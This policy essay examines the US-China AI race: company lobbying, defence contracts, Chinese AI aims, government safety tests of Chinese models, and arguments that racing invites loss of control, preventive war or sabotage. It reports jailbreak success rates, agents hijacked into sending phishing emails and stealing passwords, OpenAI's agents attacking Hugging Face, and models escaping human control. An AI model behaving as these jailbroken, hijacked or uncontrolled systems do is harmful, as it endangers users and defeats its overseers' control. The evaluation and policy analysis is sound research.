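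The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, notes in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that fixed safety standards are clear and consistent but "could handicap development", depending on what other developers do. This commercial concern applies as much to American competitors as to Chinese ones.

### China in the fight over domestic rules

Companies have named China openly in their lobbying. OpenAI used competition with China to argue for freer access to training data in its March 2025 submission to the White House, where it also supported chip controls. American law allows some copying without permission as "fair use", and authors and publishers were suing OpenAI over whether this covers training AI models. OpenAI warned that the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could use whatever data they liked while American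 companies lost fair use.

Unequal access to data would be a disadvantage, but developers who have to pay for data can still get it. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books, and it remained one of the leading developers. The settlement is only a partial test of OpenAI's warning, because a judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use. OpenAI would also have wanted free training data even without Chinese competition.

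In the same submission, OpenAI asked for relief from state AI laws for companies that worked voluntarily with the federal government. Supporters of overriding state laws, including Senator Ted Cruz, argued that differing state rules would slow American companies down and help China. But in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

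A political group called Leading the Future brought the China argument into elections. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier developers. The group said that such laws could allow China to win. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards and chip controls. That group's position is that the country can have safety rules and still stay ahead.

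Jon Decker, who runs the advocacy group American Commitment, applied the argument to Anthropic in the Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic’s ‘destroy the world’ doomerism backfired on America* (2026). He blamed Anthropic's warnings for the government's restrictions that summer on new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. He wrote that such restrictions would reserve the best AI for "government-anointed insiders" and leave everyone else behind. The June order supports his fear that officials will act arbitrarily. But Decker also accused Anthropic of wanting to stop Americans from using Chinese AI products, and ten days later Amodei published his statement opposing a ban on open-weight models.

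Many of these laws mainly require disclosure, though Decker treats all regulation as a delay. Amodei lists three that Anthropic supported, in California, New York and Illinois, and says he wanted developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Publishing a safety plan takes some staff time but does not stop a training run. The China objection is stronger against the mandatory tests he proposed in June 2026. The tests would cover every model above a certain amount of computing power and check for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He wants the government's power to block unsafe models to come with protections against political favouritism, which would also address part of Decker's complaint.

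OpenAI also went from seeking relief from state laws in 2025 to asking California in August 2026 to strengthen SB 53, the state's frontier safety law. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* calls for a duty to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, well before customers can use them, and for better cybersecurity throughout development.

Chinese progress can't easily explain that reversal. Open-weight models, many of them Chinese, had been catching up at hacking. If a closer rival made regulation too risky, OpenAI should have asked for less of it. The new developments were that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face and an unreleased model looked dangerous. A company in that position may sincerely want more rules and may also want its competitors to face the same burdens.

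### Defence work

Meta, OpenAI and Google all relaxed their limits on military work in 2024 and early 2025. OpenAI was first. In January 2024 it removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons. It said it wanted clearer rules and mentioned cybersecurity work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. OpenAI began citing China in its public case that December, when it and the weapons maker Anduril announced a partnership to improve defences against drones. Their announcement described an accelerating race between the United States and China.

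Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies and contractors in November 2024, having previously banned military use. Nick Clegg, then its head of global affairs, argued that American open models would help the United States stay ahead of China and other competitors. The timing suggests that Meta was also responding to pressure to show that its openness helped the American side too. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an older Llama model.

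In February 2025 Google deleted from its AI principles a promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Hassabis and a colleague, James Manyika, wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. They did not name China, but nearly all readers must have recognized the reference.

China is a more relevant reason for doing defence work than for getting free training data, because the American armed forces plan for a possible war with China. But China's military interest in AI was already well known in 2018, when Google adopted the promise it later deleted. By 2025 the customers had changed, and that July the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A company that kept a strict ban would have left those contracts, and any larger ones that followed,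 to its American competitors.

### Which rivalry drives haste

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing the manifestos of technology executives, thinks the race is mostly about money. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes a handful of American companies racing for market share and investors' cash. Karpf accepts that Amodei's fears are genuine but observes that they haven't led him to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. He also thinks Amodei mostly asks for rules that suit Anthropic, such as requiring tests it already carries out.

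Karpf has a practical objection to relying on outside evaluators to keep the companies honest. He argues that bank supervision works because the government imposes it and can levy heavy fines, whereas an evaluator who sits in Anthropic's offices and earns a fifth as much as the staff around them will sooner or later apply for a job there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud.

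Amodei agrees that commercial competition can cause a race to the bottom, but he believes it can also make companies more careful. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is his account of his own company's influence. If he is right, the pressure would still be much weaker on Chinese labs than on American ones, because Chinese labs seldom compete with Anthropic for recruits.

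If Chinese AI disappeared, American companies would still compete with one another, and most of the choices described here would still make commercial sense. That competition probably explains most of their day-to-day hurry, while China limits how long they could wait if they all acted together.

The China argument also has an indirect effect, which may be larger. Only a government can reliably make American competitors slow down together, and Trump and Sacks have cited China as a reason not to do so. The argument therefore helps keep the domestic race going, even where domestic competition started it.

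Companies still showed some restraint in 2026 despite the rivalry. On 20 July, OpenAI disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it had suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks after staff noticed failures that earlier tests had missed. The company wrote new tests and added closer monitoring.

In August OpenAI went further and announced a two-week pause in some of its training. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time the company had paused any part of AI development over safety. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two main reasons for the pause, the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach OpenAI's Critical rating for hacking. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards while a Critical model is being developed, which Fortune described as a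 commitment to pause. OpenAI could hardly have used the competitor clause to justify carrying on, because it would have had to confirm that a rival had an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, and the best Chinese models were months behind at hacking.

OpenAI thus kept a promise that did not depend on a deal with Beijing. Six months earlier, Anthropic had given up a similar promise as unworkable for a single company. But two weeks is a small part of even a four-month lead, and OpenAI did not stop all its work. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks is a more serious test. Both companies acted while Chinese labs kept building. Google, which kept releasing frontier models that autumn, was the competitor best placed to benefit immediately.

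Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers shared the same safety standards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

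## What China is aiming at and how its developers handle safety

Slowing down looks much riskier for American companies if Chinese developers are sprinting towards superintelligence and taking few precautions. Tests give good evidence that Chinese models have weaker safeguards than American ones. There is less evidence of a sprint, and analysts disagree about how to interpret the same Chinese documents.

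### Whether Beijing wants superintelligence

In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, issued a plan called AI+, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. It calls for AI in science, manufacturing, consumer goods and public administration. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers want AI mainly as a general-purpose technology that improves the whole economy, and that AGI is not their goal. He said they care more about competing to make models cheaper to run, get more people to use them, and put AI into physical machines. Robots and other "embodied AI" are a priority in the latest five-year plan and for a new $138 billion national venture capital fund. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) called the story of an escalating two-country race to AGI "powerful, yet misleading".

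Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues the opposite. It traces the goal of AGI to the government's 2017 AI plan, which listed the theory of general AI among its research targets. In 2020 the city of Beijing and two ministries backed a new institute to build agents with the core cognitive abilities of humans, and in 2023 the city promised to explore "new paths toward AGI". Shanghai announced an AGI programme in April 2025, the same month that Xi urged the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity" in AI. On this account, the AI+ plan completed the shift by making AGI a national goal. The paper argues that wide adoption brings growth and political support, while frontier research gives China a powerful technology under its own control.

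This evidence is strongest for the cities, which have openly paid for AGI research. At the national level, much of it depends on how one reads the Chinese word *tongyong*, which can mean "general", as in AGI, or just "general-purpose". The Jamestown Foundation cites a June 2025 industry ministry meeting at which officials were told to coordinate "general large models and industry-specific large models". Here "general" most naturally means not designed for one industry. None of the passages Jamestown quotes from the AI+ plan names AGI or gives a date for reaching it.

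A better argument is that adoption and AGI can support each other. *Wuhan's AI Development*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how exposing AI to real-world problems in Wuhan could help China reach general AI. If AI can learn things in factories and hospitals that it can't learn from text, a plan for wide adoption is also a slow route to AGI.

ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents the dispute as a debate between a believer and a sceptic. The sceptic points out that after DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng met Premier Li Qiang, the government's annual report offered only AI-enabled phones and computers and AI+, which had been in the previous year's report. The sceptic also quotes Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, who leads a central commission on science and technology, as saying that China "will not blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition".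 The believer dismisses the statement as diplomacy meant to avoid frightening Washington.

Spending is better evidence of China's aims than speeches. By Chan's figures, the four biggest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, or about $160 billion each, roughly nine times what Alibaba planned to invest in AI in an average year. Chip controls and scarce capital explain part of the gap, but Beijing hasn't done everything it could to close it. According to DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of Stanford commentaries on the five-year plan, the plan tries to stop local officials from wasting money on data centres, which many had built with little regard for demand or power supply. A government in a sprint might tolerate that waste, although it might also want its data centres in the right places. Beijing's reluctance to let companies buy Nvidia's H200 chips is harder to reconcile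 with a sprint.

### What the developers want

Several Chinese labs are more ambitious than their government. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has called AGI "a certainty" and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* names Wu and Liang as exceptions in an industry that talks less than Silicon Valley about AGI as a turning point in history. Z.ai also refers to its "AGI mission" in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026).

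*China may move toward U.S. path on AI as firms poach employees* (2026) reports that Tencent's chief AI scientist, a former OpenAI researcher, wants to build AGI, and takes this as a sign that Chinese companies are moving closer to the American approach. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, had earlier predicted that AGI would take until at least 2034, while Musk was forecasting it for 2026.

Graylin, Triolo and colleagues questioned Chinese developers and officials at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), they found that Chinese labs define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. That definition is close to the usual American one, but people differ in what they expect to happen next. Amodei expects such AI to speed up its own development. A lab that thinks of AGI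 as a very capable worker, and doesn't expect that acceleration, has less reason to race to build it.

In 2026 a second article in The Wire China argued that the release of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 had shocked people because they had mistaken Beijing's interest in adoption for a lack of interest in AGI. The two models show that Chinese labs want to stay near the frontier, but they aren't evidence that anyone in China expects superintelligence soon, because a lab would need a strong model to win customers anyway. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese labs earn little at home from text models and assistants, and depend on foreign users for growth.

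Beijing may be starting to treat the best models as strategic assets. DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, and Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July 2026 that the authorities were considering limits on foreign access to China's most capable models, including unreleased ones. But lab leaders at the conference said that nobody in government had pressed them to stop releasing open weights. Graylin and colleagues offer three explanations: the labs don't know about the plans yet, officials disagree among themselves, or the planned limits are narrower than the reports suggest.

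The public record therefore shows ambitious labs under a government that has focused mostly on AI adoption. That could change if an American company came close to superintelligence, and a secret military project might leave no public trace. Sacks's warning about handing China "the whole ball game" is more persuasive if China is already racing to build superintelligence, but the evidence for that is weak. The case for keeping advanced AI away from the Chinese army depends less on Beijing's intentions, because the army could use a powerful model whatever its developers built it for.

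### How Chinese models do in safety tests

Chinese developers publish little about the dangers of their models. According to a count that Anthropic cites, only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and none had published tests of whether their models help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The count covers only published results, so it would miss a lab that tested its models privately. By June 2026, Z.ai had published coding scores for GLM-5.2 but still no results on its hacking ability or safeguards.

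The best-known comparison is *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, in which NIST, an American government agency, tested three DeepSeek models against three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get a model to ignore its safety training, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. In a separate test, agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions that would divert them from the user's task. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.

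TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* explains that CAISI tested the DeepSeek models on its own machines rather than through the company's online service. The results therefore show what a criminal could do with a downloaded copy, but not whether DeepSeek filters requests from its own customers. The test also had a political purpose, since Trump's AI plan had ordered CAISI to evaluate Chinese models.

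Researchers outside government have since found similar weaknesses in DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that attackers with little skill got past the model's safeguards 98 to 100 per cent of the time on requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. A public jailbreak written for the previous DeepSeek model worked unchanged, so DeepSeek had apparently not fixed a known weakness. These figures cover one model and don't show how far its safeguards trail those of American models.

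In an April 2026 assessment, researchers tested Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 against GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, and found that it refused fewer dangerous requests than the American models, according to Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*. Anthropic cites the result and calls the assessment independent, although some of the researchers were affiliated with the Anthropic Fellows Program. Others came from Brown University and elsewhere. A count of refusals also doesn't measure how much a would-be attacker could learn from the answers.

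CAISI's July 2026 evaluation of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the most detailed recent one, gave a better result. The model did well on some tests and badly on others.

| Test | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|
| 30 openly malicious hacking requests, with and without public jailbreaks | Refused most of them |
| 10 tasks that required it to develop working attacks on software | Never refused |
| Sensitive biology questions | Answered fewer than other Chinese models but many more than American ones |
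| 31 public methods of hijacking an agent | None worked |
| Hijacking attacks tailored to each model | Held out longer than other open-weight models, but less well than closed American ones |

The hacking results suggest that GLM-5.2 recognises an openly criminal request but will do the same work if the user describes it neutrally. That is a serious gap, but GLM-5.2 resisted jailbreaks and hijacking better than earlier Chinese models, so at least one Chinese lab seems to have improved. The testers measured how readily the model answered biology questions and how much detail it gave, but didn't check whether the answers were correct.

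Part of the difference between the countries comes from how companies distribute their models. The American models in the safeguard tests ran with their developers' extra protections, such as separate programs that block dangerous requests. A company can run these programs on its own servers, but someone who downloads an open-weight model can leave them out. Users can also remove a downloaded model's refusals. CAISI did not try this, so its figures show how easily a user can misuse GLM-5.2 with prompts alone, and a skilled user could get further.

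Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 did no better than GLM-5.2 at refusing such work. UK AISI and CAISI reported that its safeguards did not stop it from developing attacks or trying to break into the simulated company network. The testers ran only a few cyber tests and called their findings preliminary.

Several people at Chinese labs blamed American policy. They told Graylin and colleagues that labs short of computing power are more likely to cut corners, and that Washington would let them have more chips if it really cared about safety. Testing does use chips, and a lab with few may prefer to use them to build a better model. But a shortage doesn't explain why labs publish so little of the testing they do, or why an old jailbreak still worked on V4 Pro. Lab staff also have other reasons to want the chips.

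### Rules written for a different danger

China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, while Congress has passed nothing comparable. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that Chinese regulators have recently extended the rules to AI with human-like personalities and to OpenClaw, an open-source agent.

These rules have done less about weapons and runaway systems than American readers might expect. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, and in discussions of AI it has usually meant public safety and social stability. People close to the regulators told Graylin and colleagues that officials mainly want to control information, for example by keeping AI away from politically sensitive topics. Labs follow the rules, which they already find burdensome, but generally don't treat safety as a research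 goal of their own.

In an American test of an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, NIST found that it was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Moonshot can evidently restrict what its models say when the government insists. Resisting a determined attacker is harder than avoiding a political topic, but the contrast between this censorship and weak safeguards against weapons suggests that the weakness is partly a matter of priorities.

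In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary commitments to test their models for safety. Anthropic's count from the following year shows that most of the leading labs had not yet published results. MacCarthy and Schonander cite Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who thinks China is taking AI risks more seriously, because an important technical committee has published a realistic assessment of weaknesses in Chinese models. Official guidance has also become more specific since December 2024. TC260, a national standards body, wants developers of open models to disclose risks and define prohibited uses.

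In China, several organisations share the work that the AI Security Institute does in Britain. Some of them represent the country abroad through a network, the China AI Safety and Development Association. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which trains its own models, probably has the strongest technical skills. It wrote a risk framework with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. The framework sets "red lines", outcomes that developers must never allow, and "yellow lines", which give early warning.

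The laboratory applied these ideas in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which covers seven areas of risk. In July 2025 it found that no model had crossed the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. The hacking result may no longer hold for newer models such as Kimi K3.

Graylin and colleagues also describe the laboratory's limits. It depends on government support, and it competes with the companies whose models it might have to judge. There is little public evidence that it can demand access to a model from DeepSeek or Alibaba before release, or that its findings affect whether regulators approve one.

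Another group, at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, studies the dangers and how to test for them. Its *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for evaluating frontier risks. Paul Triolo, one of the analysts at the Shanghai conference, says the institute's work extends to autonomous agents and to catastrophic and even existential risks.

Triolo left Shanghai impressed by how fast Chinese thinking about safety had changed in a year, while Graylin, writing in the same collection, stressed how little attention labs pay to loss of control. Triolo was mostly describing research institutes, and Graylin was mostly describing commercial labs and regulators. The institutes understand the dangers that worry Amodei but don't appear to have the power to delay a release.

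In November 2026 Concordia AI brought the two groups closer by writing a framework with Z.ai for open-weight models. In it, Tse and colleagues adopt the earlier red and yellow lines but argue that developers of open models should act on warning signs sooner, because they can't monitor users or withdraw a model after release.

They also warn of accidents. Customers often train an open model further on their own data, and even harmless data can weaken its safeguards. If a popular model has a flaw, many products inherit it, and the model's developer can't force anyone to install a corrected version. The framework doesn't list loss of control among the risks that open release makes worse, because the researchers found no substantial evidence that open release increases that risk.

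By this reasoning, Z.ai should have been especially wary of releasing GLM-5.2, which readily developed attacks on software. The company released that model five months before it published the framework. The framework is voluntary and does not settle when a developer should keep a model closed, so its effect will have to be judged by Z.ai's future releases.

### Chinese replies to the American debate

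China's foreign ministry was nearly as hostile to Amodei's September essay as the Global Times was. The ministry said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, the Associated Press reported. Sacks believed China had already rejected a slowdown, but the ministry and the newspaper mainly rejected Amodei's terms, which included keeping the chip controls. Neither said what China would do if both countries accepted the same limits.

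Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state media, wrote that before serious talks can happen, the United States must show that safety rules are "equally effective for its own model companies". That condition gives Americans a reason to regulate their own developers before they have a deal. It would also let Beijing put off talks for as long as Washington has no binding rules.

Chinese security officials fear American AI much as Anthropic fears Chinese AI. Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, warned that people could use powerful models from Anthropic and OpenAI to turn software flaws into weapons against China's critical infrastructure. He also warned of threats to "political and ideological security", a danger to the Communist Party's control that American safety plans are unlikely to address. According to Anthropic, after it announced Mythos, a Chinese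 cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun. Anthropic uses the remark to show how much a lead is worth, but the remark also shows that each American advance can give China a reason to hurry.

Others in China were more open to cooperation. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank under Chen's ministry, has proposed that the two countries agree on shared terms for AI risks. This would help officials on both sides recognise when they were describing the same incident, though it would not limit anyone's models. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing that there was "a growing need" for cooperation on AI.

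The Chinese researchers and executives who spoke to Graylin and colleagues were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would keep its side of an agreement. Sacks makes the same complaint about China. Several of the interviewees supported an international standard for safety evaluations without being asked about it.

Graylin thinks proposals about hackers and terrorists have a better chance with Chinese regulators than proposals about AI escaping human control. Xi may be more receptive to concerns about control than his regulators are. He devoted part of his speech at the Shanghai conference to keeping AI safe and controllable, and a leading safety researcher joked that those remarks "could have been written by me". Amodei's case for pacing relies heavily on the risk of losing control of AI. So far, that risk seems to interest Chinese safety institutes more than it interests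 the labs and regulators that would have to carry out a slowdown.

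## The argument that racing defeats its own purpose

Several researchers think a race to superintelligence could ruin even the country that won it, which would make China's intentions matter less. Most of them accept, at least for the sake of argument, that superintelligence could let one country dominate the others, which is what makes racing attractive. But they argue, for different reasons, that trying to get it first would make a country less safe.

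### A prize that endangers its owner

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from two assumptions that supporters of a race have to make: that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival.

People who expect AI to give the leader a decisive advantage must expect AI to advance suddenly from systems rivals can match to one that overwhelms them all. If AI improved armies gradually, rivals could build similar systems or interfere with the leader's project before it was finished. The new system would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, or a rival could still threaten to retaliate.

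Developers would be most likely to lose control of an AI during such a jump in capability, because methods that control one generation may fail on a far more capable one, and there would be little time to invent new methods. Losing control would also have worse consequences, since a system that can defeat every foreign army can presumably defeat its owner's army too.

A country that kept control of a superintelligence could still lose its democracy. The company, project leader or security agency that operated the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as America had over China, which would make a coup much easier. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence would need principles that override its operators' instructions, just as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. Choosing those principles is partly political, and a hurried, secret project would leave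 the public out of it.

The winner would also have to avoid a war with the loser, so it faces three barriers. If, for illustration, it had a 90 per cent chance of getting past each one, it would have only a 73 per cent chance of getting past all three.

A government might race anyway. In Katzke and Futerman's example, American leaders are about to build a superintelligence and put the risk of losing control of it at 10 per cent. They think there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if they stop, and they consider being at China's mercy as bad as losing control. They therefore build, because the risk is lower than if they stop.

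By the same comparison, they should stop when China's chance of building the system is lower than the risk they would run by building it themselves. If they counted war and a coup as equally bad and put the total risk at 27 per cent, stopping would already be better. If they put the risk at only 2 per cent, they should stop only if they were more than 98 per cent sure that China would hold back. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the checks on an agreement could be "far from perfect" and still work. This holds only if building the system is very dangerous, and they take no position on how likely a loss of control is.

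Supporters of racing can reply that speed also helps safety research, an argument that *Against racing to AGI* sets out before rejecting the case for racing. Researchers may need highly capable models to study, and such models could do some of the research themselves. OpenAI once planned to build an automated safety researcher, but it disbanded the team responsible in 2024 and reportedly never gave the team the 20 per cent of computing power it had promised. The idea may still be sound, but a company in a hurry won't necessarily use its models for safety research.

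Another reply is that few people in Washington want a race to superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman themselves distinguish such a race from seeking a general technological lead over China, which they call the dominant aim in American politics. Their argument applies fully to Aschenbrenner, who expects superintelligence to be decisive, but less to someone who wants better cyber defences and more customers for American chips.

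The case against racing also includes risks other than losing control of AI. *Against racing to AGI* lists five possible catastrophes, including a preventive war, misuse by whoever controls the AI, and a gradual handover of decisions to AI systems that each follow their instructions. Each depends on different assumptions, so someone who thinks AI will be easy to control still has to address most of them.

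### Why a losing rival might attack

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make its rival feel less safe and respond in kind. A race to superintelligence would be a severe case, because the trailing state might expect to lose everything at once.

States have considered attacking in similar situations. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recalls that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. In the early 1960s, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack happened, which shows that governments can be tempted to strike first and still decide against it.

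Katzke and Futerman see only three ways in which America could race without a serious risk of war:

- China might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then it would not be racing either.
- America might hide its progress, which would be very hard with a project that needed enormous data centres.
- China might think it could still win, but then the race would be close, and America would have none of the spare time for safety that a lead is supposed to provide.

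Chinese spies could erase America's lead by stealing its research, but security that stops them gives China more reason to use force. One war game about an AI race regularly ended with the trailing countries fighting the leader. A game is weak evidence of what governments would do, but the players evidently found an attack plausible.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are more doubtful that a race would lead to preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until somebody builds it. China and the United States also have nuclear weapons, and neither is likely to start a war over what looks like harmless computing. Rendall and colleagues think the danger would grow if one country could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips,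 and a race would also make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war.

Fear could cause a war even if superintelligence turned out to be less powerful than expected. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces from superintelligence. If he is right but governments don't believe him, they may launch more readily in a crisis. Governments can count each other's missiles but not each other's AI capabilities, so each might expect to win a war. A weaker state might let machines decide when to launch. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for this.

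### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running Scale AI when they wrote their paper. They think the threat of attack could keep the peace, and they call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. Each government would make clear that it was ready to disable any foreign AI project that seemed likely to dominate the world or escape human control. Governments that expected this would have little reason to start such a project.

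Their paper describes increasingly severe measures:

1. Spies find out what a rival's developers are building.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage the project, for example by corrupting its training data so that the model performs badly.
3. Hackers openly attack a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant.
4. Missiles hit the data centre or its power supply.
5. The attacker threatens other things that the rival values.

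Hendrycks and colleagues think that no country could reliably protect such a project. A huge underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders could still sabotage it. To keep an attack from starting a wider war by mistake, the researchers want governments to explain in advance how they might escalate and to put large data centres far from cities. They also want inspections, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs consumer chatbots.

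The scheme requires much less trust than a treaty. A government that thinks Chinese promises are worthless could still hold back for fear of sabotage. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage also counts against this proposal, because China would see such a project from space and would not wait for America to finish it.

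It is hard to know when to carry out the threat. Progress towards superintelligence could look like normal work in ordinary data centres, whereas everyone would notice a nuclear attack. Amodei says that recursive self-improvement is already starting, so there may be no obvious moment to act. A government that moved too early would be attacking a normal business, but one that waited might be too late, since Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year.

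Secret sabotage is also a poor way to send a warning. The paper points out that training runs fail for many reasons, which gives saboteurs cover. But a lab that doesn't know it was attacked may try again, and a lab that has had an ordinary failure may wrongly blame China. An open attack would send a clearer warning but would be more dangerous.

Hendrycks and colleagues think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary, but Rendall and colleagues say it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough to stop a project. If cyberattacks only delayed it, a government would have to either accept the project or bomb a nuclear power, and an early threat of bombing would be hard to believe. Hendrycks and colleagues give good reasons to expect interference with an open bid for dominance, but much weaker reasons to expect that interference to stay limited.

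### Whether talk of a race creates one

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies frontier AI risk, wrote the 2025 article in The Wire China arguing that China isn't racing to AGI. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying elsewhere that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They warn that China may feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely believed. Americans would speed up because they believed China was racing, and China would speed up in response, making the original belief true.

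Transformer names Wang among the executives who have spent years arguing that America is in a race with China and must win at all costs. In a paper with Hendrycks and Schmidt, he warns against a government project to monopolise superintelligence. He can consistently want America to win commercially and oppose such a project, but a Chinese official might not trust the distinction.

There is good evidence that talk of a race affects American policy, since Trump and Sacks have both cited China as a reason not to slow down. The evidence about Chinese reactions is mixed. China's foreign ministry condemned Amodei's September essay, and its minister of state security described Anthropic's and OpenAI's models as a threat, but the minister was reacting to what the models could do rather than to talk of a race. China's most expensive response, replacing American chip technology, began years before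 ChatGPT and became much more urgent in 2018, when Washington cut off ZTE.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's two claims are also somewhat in tension. According to The Wire China, American talk of a race to AGI began with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. If China still isn't racing about four years later, that talk has not yet been enough to start a race. He could reply that a real American Manhattan Project would provoke a faster response than talk does.

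America has not consistently acted as if it were in such a race either. Rendall and colleagues point out that it approved sales of H200 chips to China, and that neither country has imposed the kind of secrecy seen in the nuclear arms race. This makes the warning more useful, because the two countries may still be able to avoid a race.

Even if China did respond, racing could still be America's best choice. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* notes that the two superpowers kept trying to outdo each other in the space race, and says that a bet can look profitable until one considers how others will react. But it separately states the view that critics of racing have to refute, which is that racing remains the best way to make American values prevail even after rivals react. Critics would have to show that the reaction would harm America more than racing would help it, which is much harder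 than showing that China would react.

### Safety work that rivals can share

Some AI disasters would harm both countries wherever they began. A virus designed with AI in one country could infect people in the other, and AI agents that escaped human control could attack computers anywhere. Helping China prevent such disasters would not shorten America's lead unless the help also made Chinese models more capable.

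Sharing safety research with a rival can sometimes also improve the rival's AI. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which improved both safety and performance. Sharing was simpler in the early 1960s, when America gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons, because the early devices could be explained without giving away weapons secrets.

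Bucknall and colleagues ask whether joint work would advance AI everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal sensitive information, or give a partner a chance to do harm. The table summarises their answers for four areas of research.

| Area | Example | Main danger | Difficulty of sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ways to check claims about AI | Confirming how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors learn about a rival's chips or security, or build in a hidden way to cheat | Lower |
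| Common rules and procedures | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | Governments push for standards that favour their own companies | Lower |
| Shared tools and computing power | A research cluster that both countries can use | A partner uses it to build dangerous AI or plants a hidden flaw | Higher |
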